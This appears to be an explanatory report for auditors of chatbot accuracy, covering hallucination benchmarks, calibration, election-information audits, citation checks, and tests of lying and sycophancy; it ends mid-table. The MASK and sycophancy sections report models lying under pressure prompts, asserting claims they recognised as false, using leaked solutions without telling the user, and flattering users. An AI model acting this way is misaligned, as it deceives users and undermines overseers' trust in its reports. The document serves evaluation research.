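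Declining is pointless for a model told to guess, so in that condition it picked the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in accuracy come from this second attempt. The check also raised the net score when no rubric was stated, so much of the benefit comes from the penalty alone. Stating the rubric had a separate effect, clearest in the scores without the check, where GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

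Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state how confident they want a chatbot to be. Product auditors should therefore include questions worded as users would normally ask them, and fix the penalty for wrong answers beforehand. Kalai and colleagues place much of the responsibility on public leaderboards, and three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI. Developers can also penalise errors in their own training, however the leaderboards score them.

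### AA-Omniscience and the most accurate models

One public leaderboard already penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience*. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The models have no web search or other tools, so the test measures what they have stored and whether they decline to answer when they lack the information. The headline figure is the net score, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

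Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have outscored nearly all of them. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, which was only slightly above zero.

Models have since improved a great deal, but the most accurate ones still often answer when they should decline. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The previous model, Fable 5, had lower figures for both, 65.4% and 63.6%. By these figures, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of all the questions and Fable 5 on about 22%. Both had a net score of about 43, because the newer model's extra wrong answers offset its extra right ones. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would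 have led by almost 4 points.

A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate for two reasons. First, a model that attempts nearly every question gets more lucky guesses and declines few questions. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so most of its failures were wrong answers. Second, the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and this group shrinks as the model learns more. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 100 of the 200 questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 710 right, 190 wrong and 100 declined. Its hallucination rate rises from 49% to 66%, although it gives no more wrong answers than before.

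A model's net score can therefore improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%. Other models have improved on both measures, so developers can evidently reduce wrong answers without losing correct ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher.

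All of these figures come from the original questions. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the original version, such as GPT-6 Astra's 51%, cannot be compared with scores on version 1.1.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the new leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. But versions of Fable 5.2 held the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so the two Gemini models scored no higher than 64 and can have answered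 at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

Which model is better again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 is ahead at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 the same answers would score about −29, which is worse than declining every question. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the question stated such a penalty, but only an open-rubric test could show whether it would.

Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of failures that are not wrong answers a weight of 5%. With these weights, Model B would earn 8.7 of the 15 points and Model A 8.4, although Model A ranks higher on the net score.

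### Calibration error

The penalty rule assumes that a model can tell how likely it is to be right. To test this, an auditor asks for a confidence figure with each answer, groups answers with similar figures, and compares the stated confidence in each group with the share that are correct. Suppose Model A's 900 attempted answers look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
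|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 9 points |
| 80% | 250 | 170 | 68% | 12 points |
| 60% | 150 | 80 | 53% | 7 points |

Weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group gives the expected calibration error:

(500 × 9 + 250 × 12 + 150 × 7)/900 ≈ 9 points

Model A is overconfident at every level, so its stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should answer. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. By its own figures, it would answer the top two groups and decline the third. But the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right only 68% of the time, and they lose 70 points (170 − 3 × 80). The top group alone earns 220 points, against 150 for the top two and 20 for all three. The confidence figures are still useful because higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, and a user who had seen the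 table could read "80%" as "about two in three".

Calibration error cannot replace the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and have no calibration error. Another could answer everything correctly with 0% confidence and have the worst possible calibration error without hallucinating. Calibration error also covers only the answers a model gives, so an auditor should report it alongside the number of questions the model declined. The result also depends on how the auditor groups the answers, because overconfident answers in law and underconfident ones in medicine can cancel out if they are in the same group.

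### Faulty keys, leaked questions and misgraded answers

Models are sometimes marked wrong because the test itself is faulty. A question about when a state "introduced" its voter identification law has two defensible answers, the year the law passed and the year it took effect. If the answer key contains only one, a correct answer may count as a hallucination. Generating questions automatically can produce many such faults. According to an earlier page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, an AI agent generated its questions from academic and industry sources, and version 1.1 corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken.

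Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining errors. If 2 of the 12 percentage points that Fable 5.2 lost to wrong answers were really faults in the key, its accuracy would be 81% instead of 79%, and its net score 71 instead of 67. That difference is as large as the gap between first and fourth place on many leaderboards. When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the key may be wrong, and an auditor should look up those questions again before publishing.

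The grader can also make mistakes when the answer key is correct. AA-Omniscience uses an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to mark each response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Partial answers count as failures but not as hallucinations. An AI grader may reject a valid answer because it uses a different name or unit, or accept a wrong one because it is long and fluent. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores on its wider index rose slightly, but the rankings stayed largely the same. An auditor who checks the grader by hand should sample answers marked correct as well as those marked incorrect, because reviewing only the incorrect ones can raise a model's score but never lower it.

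Leaked questions distort the result in the other direction, because a model can recall the answers from its training. The usual defence is to keep most questions private and publish a small sample. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index in September to prevent gaming. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions at launch and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Models had little chance to learn the new public questions before then, so the comparison mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If later models do much better on the public set than on the private one, leakage will be the likely reason.

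### Declining too often

A model may have a low hallucination rate because it declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, or merely because it declines often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the v1.1 board, at 8%. The auditor therefore needs to know how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

Evaluators can estimate how many of the declined questions a model could have answered by asking the questions again with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did. GPT-5-mini's declines fell from 63.2% of the questions to 1.5%, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its new guesses were right, so declining was usually the right choice. Claude Opus 4.5's scores imply that it originally declined about a third of the questions. Its accuracy rose by 9 points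 when it had to guess, which suggests that it could have answered about a quarter of those it declined. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, declining was still better on average, but a user who could easily check the answers might have preferred the guesses.

The three categories also don't include hedged answers. "Probably 2013, but check with the county clerk" is more useful than "I don't know" and less risky than a flat "2013", but a grader must usually grade it as if it were one of those two. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would like tests to give credit for hedging. Until tests do, the auditor should decide before grading how to mark hedged answers and apply the same rule to every model.

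Finally, a system may decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. A safety filter may block a medical question, or a developer may have told its chatbot to avoid elections. If a chatbot refuses to say which documents a state accepts at the polls, the auditor should record a policy refusal rather than an abstention. Counting it as an abstention would credit the chatbot with recognising a gap in its knowledge, when it may have known the answer.

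## Checking long answers and answers about current events

A grader can mark a short answer such as "2013" right or wrong, but a reply of several paragraphs may contain twenty statements, most of them true. Questions about current events are even harder to grade, because the correct answer may change after the auditor writes the answer key.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Evaluators usually check a long answer in four steps:

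1. Split it into claims that each assert one thing and make sense on their own.
2. Look for evidence on each claim, in sources fixed beforehand.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable.
4. Combine the marks into a score.

Suppose a voter in Utah asks about voting by mail before the 2026 midterms, and a chatbot replies: "Your ballot has a space for four digits of identification, and the law requires you to fill it in. Election Day is November 4, 2026. The identification rule will reduce turnout." An evaluator would mark it like this:

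| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Utah mail ballots have a space for four digits of identification | State election rules | Supported |
| The law requires voters to fill it in | State election rules | Supported |
| Election Day is November 4, 2026 | The official date is November 3 | Contradicted |
| The rule will reduce turnout | A forecast that no source can settle yet | Undecidable |

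The score depends on how the evaluator combines the marks. The answer scores one-half if every claim counts and two-thirds if the undecidable one is left out, and it fails if the rule allows no errors. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing any answers. The evaluator should also count undecidable claims separately, because otherwise a chatbot that made mostly undecidable claims could look very accurate.

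Now suppose the chatbot corrects the date and drops the forecast. Every remaining claim is true, but the answer omits that in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without the digits by verifying the voter's signature. Someone who has already mailed a ballot without the digits may think it won't be counted.

Both faults appeared in real answers collected for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a test of voting information by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Two answers from Meta's chatbot gave the wrong Election Day. When the researchers asked directly about Utah's digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those also mentioned the signature check.

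To catch omissions, the evaluator has to list in advance the points a complete answer needs. If the list for Utah is the digits, the signature check, the return deadline and Election Day, the corrected answer is 100% accurate but only 50% complete.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide errors in how the claims are connected. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the failings of chatbots' news answers, lists wrong chronology, false causal links and overgeneralisation as well as invented facts. An evaluator might split "Turnout fell because the state passed an identification law" into two true claims, that turnout fell and that the state passed the law. The evaluator needs to check the causal link as a third claim.

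### How often automated checkers are wrong

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the work. FActScore, which Min and colleagues released in 2023, splits biographies into single facts and checks each against Wikipedia. Its automated estimates of a model's average score came within 2 percentage points of the score from human checkers. Its verdicts on individual claims can be less reliable, since the average can be accurate even when some verdicts are wrong, as long as wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims cancel out.

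SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, runs web searches for each claim instead of relying on one reference work. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they found SAFE right in 76. This implies SAFE was wrong on roughly 7% of all claims, not counting any that both it and the annotators got wrong. Agreement with people is an imperfect test of a checker, because the annotators made more mistakes than SAFE.

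Even small error rates matter when one error fails the whole answer. If each of n claims has an independent chance e of being wrong, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 4 claims has an 11% chance of containing an error, and one with 12 claims has a 31% chance. A chatbot that makes more claims per answer will therefore fail more often than one that makes fewer, even if both are equally accurate per claim. False alarms add up in the same way, so a checker that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims will fail 31% of flawless 12-claim answers.

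Finding the claims to check is also difficult. Santa Clara University's *Detecting journalistic sourcing at scale* tested how well 13 models could list the sourced statements in news stories. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% accuracy, and no model scored above 56% at identifying why the journalist had included a source. Newer models have since replaced both, but an auditor should still check by hand for claims the software missed and review how it marked the ones it found.

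### Voting rules and dated answer keys

ISD's test shows how much preparation a good answer key takes. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 20 questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 prompts. For each state, 15 questions were ones voters might ask, and five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims. For the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote full answers from official sources, including the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes as of June 2026. An AI model compared the chatbots' answers with this key and flagged possible faults, then seven analysts graded each answer.

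In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. About 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots answered fully 42% of the time in Spanish and 77% of the time in English.

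OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, once each, so chance could explain the gap between the top two but not their lead over the rest. ISD chose states with recent rule changes, litigation or past controversies, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole country. The researchers tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces, whose instructions and safeguards can differ from those in the apps voters use.

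Many of the errors were outdated rules. All the models except Gemini said that Arizona voters had five business days after Election Day to resolve a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but the limit for the 2026 elections was five calendar days. Election Day was November 3, so the deadline was November 8 rather than November 10, and a voter who trusted the chatbot could have arrived two days late. Every model also said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a ballot in Pennsylvania, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

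An answer key for such questions should therefore record where each answer applies, when someone last checked it, and the authority behind it. For Arizona, the authority is the state law that changed the deadline, and the entry should have an expiry date because the change covers only the 2024 to 2026 elections. The chatbot's answers need dates too. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that official data on registration, deadlines and polling places was live in ChatGPT, so the June results may no longer describe ChatGPT's answers.

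The chatbots handled false claims better than procedural details. They refuted the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and rarely endorsed them. But fact-checkers had already widely covered most of the claims. On a less concrete question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six chatbots failed to refute the claim. The results may therefore not generalise to new or local rumours, for which chatbots have fewer fact-checks to draw on.

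### Asking the same questions every day

ISD asked each question once, which cannot show whether a chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact designed its benchmark to find out. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

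- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness;
- consistency over time and across different wordings;
- civic responsibility, which covers balance, misinformation and support for informed participation.

The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. The chatbots answered many of them reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic subjects. However, they repeatedly presented outdated policies or figures as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. When a question gives no location, evaluators therefore need to specify in the answer key whether the chatbot should list the differences between the nations or ask where the user lives.

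Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers. This repetition gives a good estimate of how often the chatbot changes its answers, but a much weaker one of how it would do on other subjects. To estimate that, an auditor would need more questions rather than more days.

The choice of authority also affects the score. The ODI, a British data institute, checks chatbots' answers about public services against the government website gov.uk in its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark. Gov.uk is a sensible authority for tax rules, but a true statement that it doesn't cover could count as unsupported.

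When experts disagree, as they do about how voter identification laws affect turnout, no single authority can settle the question. The answer key should list the credible estimates, the studies behind them and the date of the search.

### What multiple choice concealed in the Stanford audit

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested six chatbots with web search on news that was only hours old. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected stories from six regional BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French-language Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, with five options each. Every chatbot answered all 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash itself scored highest, at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o-mini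 scored 69.0%.

These scores are higher than a user should expect, because a list of options helps a chatbot that has not found the answer. Without web search, the models still got 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right, compared with 20% for random guessing, although the events had happened after their training.

Suzgun and colleagues measured the effect of multiple choice by asking one day's questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them, so the error rate more than doubled. The models ranked in the same order both ways, so multiple choice was good enough for ranking them but not for estimating how often a reader should expect a mistake.

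Well-formed questions also made the chatbots look more reliable than they were. In one follow-up test, the researchers changed one detail in each question to make its premise false. For example, a BBC story had credited the Center for Progressive Reform with an estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate, so the correct answer was "insufficient information". Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false premises but chose the correct answer only 46% of the time, although in conversation, pointing out the mistake would at least have warned the user.

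All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other regions. They often answered from English-language pages. For example, a BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English page that gave the figure as 10–12%. The researchers ran every search from the United States, which may have made English pages more prominent than they would be in India.

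The sailor answer is wrong according to the key, but the English page may have used a different year or definition. In about a third of the 1,497 errors that the researchers classified, the chatbot likewise used a relevant source whose details differed from the BBC's. "Accuracy" in this audit therefore partly means agreement with one news story. If the question named the story and its date, researchers could distinguish a failure to find that source from a false statement about the world.

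### NewsBench and composite failure rates

*Introducing NewsBench*, published by the startup Forum AI in May 2026, reported that a chatbot's answer to a question about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, the most alarming figure of the four audits. The company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and graded 12,542 answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality.

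The 90% is a composite failure rate, which counts an answer as flawed if it fails on factual accuracy, neutrality or sources. Such rates rise quickly as tests are added. An answer with an independent 80% chance of passing each of three tests would pass all three only 51% of the time. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the factual error rate for the election answers at nearly 36%. At least 54% of the answers therefore failed on neutrality or sources but had no factual error that the graders found.

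The published averages do not make clear what those other failures were. Forum AI describes the flaws as factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media. Across all subjects, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state-controlled media, so at most about 40% of answers could have had either flaw. Either election answers did much worse than average on these tests, or the source test also counted other kinds of sources. Commercial sources, such as retailers and investment banks, appeared in over 45% of all answers.

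A composite also gives a developer little idea of what to fix. If the chatbots stopped making factual errors, the failure rate on election questions could still be anywhere from 54% to 90%. And a wrong registration deadline would count the same as an accurate trade figure with a link to a Chinese state newspaper, although only the wrong deadline could keep someone from voting.

The separate scores are more useful. About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Comparisons of these rates should account for the number of claims per answer, since longer answers have more chances to contain an error. To test neutrality, Forum AI gave the models the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini engaged with both without taking a side, while ChatGPT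 agreed with whichever it was given and Grok took the right-wing position both times.

Experts could not have read all 12,542 answers, so Forum AI built AI graders to reproduce their judgements. The company's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains the process. Staff interviewed former officials, journalists and other specialists about how they would assess an answer to a hard political question, and turned their reasoning into written criteria. The experts then applied the criteria to real chatbot answers. Where they disagreed or a criterion was unclear, the company revised the wording and tried again. Finally, it calibrated the AI graders on the experts' ratings and the reasoning behind them. It refers the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel.

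The finished graders agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often answers fail. If experts failed a quarter of answers on neutrality, a grader that passed everything would agree with them 75% of the time. Expert judgement also helps more with neutrality than with a stock price or a date, which a grader has to look up. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data. With answer-level data, outsiders could recheck the disputed facts and recalculate the composite without the source test.

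### Checking the citations

To check a citation, an evaluator needs to open the link to confirm that the source exists, read the source to see whether it supports the claim, and find out who publishes it. Software can do much of the first check, although Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini's citations were redirect links that their program could not trace to the underlying pages.

The second check, whether the source supports the claim, takes longer. A page on a state's election website may still describe the 2024 rules or not contain the claim at all, even though the link looks authoritative. Suzgun and colleagues cite medical research in which 30% to 50% of individual statements may have lacked adequate support from their sources. In their own audit, they found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

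The third check matters most where a publisher conceals its purpose. Political groups in the United States, for example, run websites that resemble local newspapers. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published much more. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the 48.2% does not estimate how often chatbots cite partisan sites when answering election questions in general.

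An NPR test in October 2026 also found disguised campaign material. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of lookalike sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those tested. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a search system can evidently filter them out.

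These results seem to conflict with ISD's, in which de la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sources. But ISD asked mainly about voting procedures, for which every state publishes official guidance, and government pages made up 60% of the citations in answers to ISD's ordinary questions. A little-known House candidate may have almost no independent coverage, which makes an answer more likely to rely on a campaign site. An audit of election sources should therefore include questions about both candidates and procedures, and report the results separately.

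Comparing a chatbot with ordinary search engines helps show whether it makes matters worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. The chatbots repeated or failed to challenge false claims less often than the top search results did. A chatbot's 15% rate of citing state media may therefore be no worse than what its users would otherwise find, although a search page shows them several publishers to choose from.

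Good sources do not guarantee a correct answer. Claude had the best average source quality in NewsBench but made errors in 41% of its answers. In ISD's test, government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these two models were the most accurate. A lack of citations was a much clearer warning sign, as only a third of the answers without them were complete.

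## Testing whether a model misstates what it holds true or bends to the user

A truthfulness score cannot detect lying, because it compares an answer only with the facts. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that a state does not accept university identity cards at the polls, when it does. The chatbot may be mistaken about the rule, or it may have the rule right but be following a campaign's system prompt to discourage students from voting.

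An auditor can tell a misstatement from an honest mistake by asking about the same fact twice, once in a neutral setting and once where the chatbot has a reason to answer differently. A chatbot that says "accepted" in the neutral setting but "not accepted" to the student has contradicted its own answer. If it says "not accepted" both times, it has probably made an honest mistake.

### The MASK benchmark

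MASK, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, applies this comparison to 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and kept 500 private, to check whether developers had fitted their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that makes a false statement about the proposition attractive.
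2. Ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
3. Have a second language model record which answer, if any, each reply asserts.
4. Compare the answer under pressure with the neutral answer to measure honesty, and the neutral answer with the facts to measure accuracy.

By this definition, a model lies if its neutral answers agree with each other but it asserts something different under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because a model that believed the claim would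 be changing its mind rather than lying.

The study tested 30 models. Among the ten with listed lie rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 26.6%, and Grok 2 the highest, at 63.0%. No leading model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, since many replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

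The negative correlation could partly reflect how the lie rate is calculated. The rate is the share of all examples on which the model lies, including those where it has no consistent neutral answer and so cannot lie. Suppose a large model has a consistent answer on 90% of the examples and lies on 40% of those, while a small one has a consistent answer on 60% and lies on half of those. The large model's lie rate is 36% and the small one's is 30%, although the small model lies more often when it has a consistent answer. Larger models did give consistent answers more often. In a reply to a reader, Ren and colleagues said that leaving out the examples without a consistent answer gave qualitatively similar results, but meant comparing models on different examples. The lie rate also includes evasive replies in the denominator, so a model that evaded every question would have a rate of zero. An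 auditor should therefore report evasions separately.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a later experiment with the same design, in which greater capability again did not guarantee honesty. Models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than how large it is.

MASK's lie rates do not estimate how often chatbots lie in ordinary use. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, says the prompt writers tested their work on seven models from 2024 to find prompts that elicited lies.

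### Current scores and the role-play objection

Newer models do much better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published charts, Claude Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK in 2026, where the rate is the share of examples on which a model doesn't contradict itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. Some of the improvement may come from developers having had access to the test's public examples since 2025.

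Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a lower honesty rate for Mythos 5.1 than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traces the decline to system prompts that ask for conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false but went along with the request because it judged it "low-harm".

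The main dispute about MASK is whether this is lying. A reader of the newsletter issue Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* objected that the results may show only that capable models are better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* applies a version of this view in its "MASK-Rectified" test, which does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9% for dishonesty on this test, and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for an earlier coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The models and the grading both differ, so the figures do not show how much more honest Grok has become.

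The objection is convincing when the person reading the answer knows it is a performance. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) treats writing disinformation on request as a question of harm rather than of honesty towards the user, who is not deceived. The student at the start of this section, by contrast, cannot see the campaign's instructions. An auditor can grade both kinds of case but should publish separate rates for users who asked for the falsehood and users who did not know about the instruction.

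MASK also does not measure deception by silence. Anthropic tested this separately with coding tasks whose solutions were in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. Yet in Anthropic's automated audit of simulated conversations, the same model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had finished a task.

### What the neutral answer can establish

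The neutral answer is only a proxy for what a model holds true. A chatbot trained to deny some fact in every setting would give the same false answer with and without pressure, and the test would wrongly count that as an honest mistake. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than it would with a real user.

Ren and colleagues offer two replies. First, they count a neutral answer as a belief only if it stays consistent across repeated and indirect questions. Second, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied earlier, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is useful support, but it compares one set of outputs with another. Mythos 5.1's reasoning is more direct evidence, because the model wrote that the claim was false before asserting it.

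Even if nobody can establish what a model "really" believes, a contradiction of its consistent neutral answer is worth reporting.

The wording of the neutral question also affects the result. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), three models gave false answers as instructed and then rated them. They put the probability that the answers were true at 5% to 12% on average, but their stated confidence in defending them was 21% to 52%. An auditor should therefore ask whether a statement is true rather than whether the model stands by it.

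Grading errors also limit these tests. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. An error rate of about 14% matters little when lie rates range from 27% to 63%, but it is larger than the lie rates developers now report. Faulty answer keys can also distort results. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an AI checker reviewed a dataset that labels a model as lying if it gives a wrong answer only when the question looks dangerous. The checker disputed the answer key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

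### Three tests of sycophancy

In many MASK examples the pressure comes from an instruction. In tests of sycophancy it comes from the user's own opinions and wishes.

In the best-known test, the evaluator challenges the model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in an early version, asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In another design, the user gives a view before the model answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right on its own, then adds a suggestion in favour of a wrong answer, so ignorance cannot explain a switch to that answer.

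A third kind of test asks the model to judge the user's conduct. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests for excessive protection of the user's self-image. These questions rarely have an answer key, so the auditor needs a comparison. Suppose a user promised to drive a neighbour to the polling station, stayed home because they were tired, and asks whether that was wrong. The auditor can tell the model the same story about a stranger. If the model excuses the user but blames the stranger, it is flattering the user.

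A good result on one test does not predict a good result on another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 replayed conversations. In one part, the model judged 240 short first-person accounts of everyday conduct as wrong or acceptable, then received one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A control conversation omitted only the pushback, because models sometimes change their answers when asked twice. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed with pushback than in the control, in percentage points.

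| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5-mini looks far more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 in the first column and far less sycophantic in the second. Across ten models, the rankings from stated opinions and from bare disputes had an average correlation of −0.01. xAI's sycophancy rate of 0.04% for Grok 4.6 comes from an internal test in which the user supplies misleading context, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to "are you sure?".

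The effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger when a model's own verdicts on an account were divided than when they had always been the same. A test of easy questions, such as the date of Election Day, would therefore understate how far a chatbot might bend on the disputed evidence about turnout.

### Which changes count as sycophancy

Changing an answer after pushback is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 yes-or-no questions about which documents states accept at the polls, and replies to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results fall into four cells:

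| | Changed after pushback | Kept after pushback |
|---|---|---|
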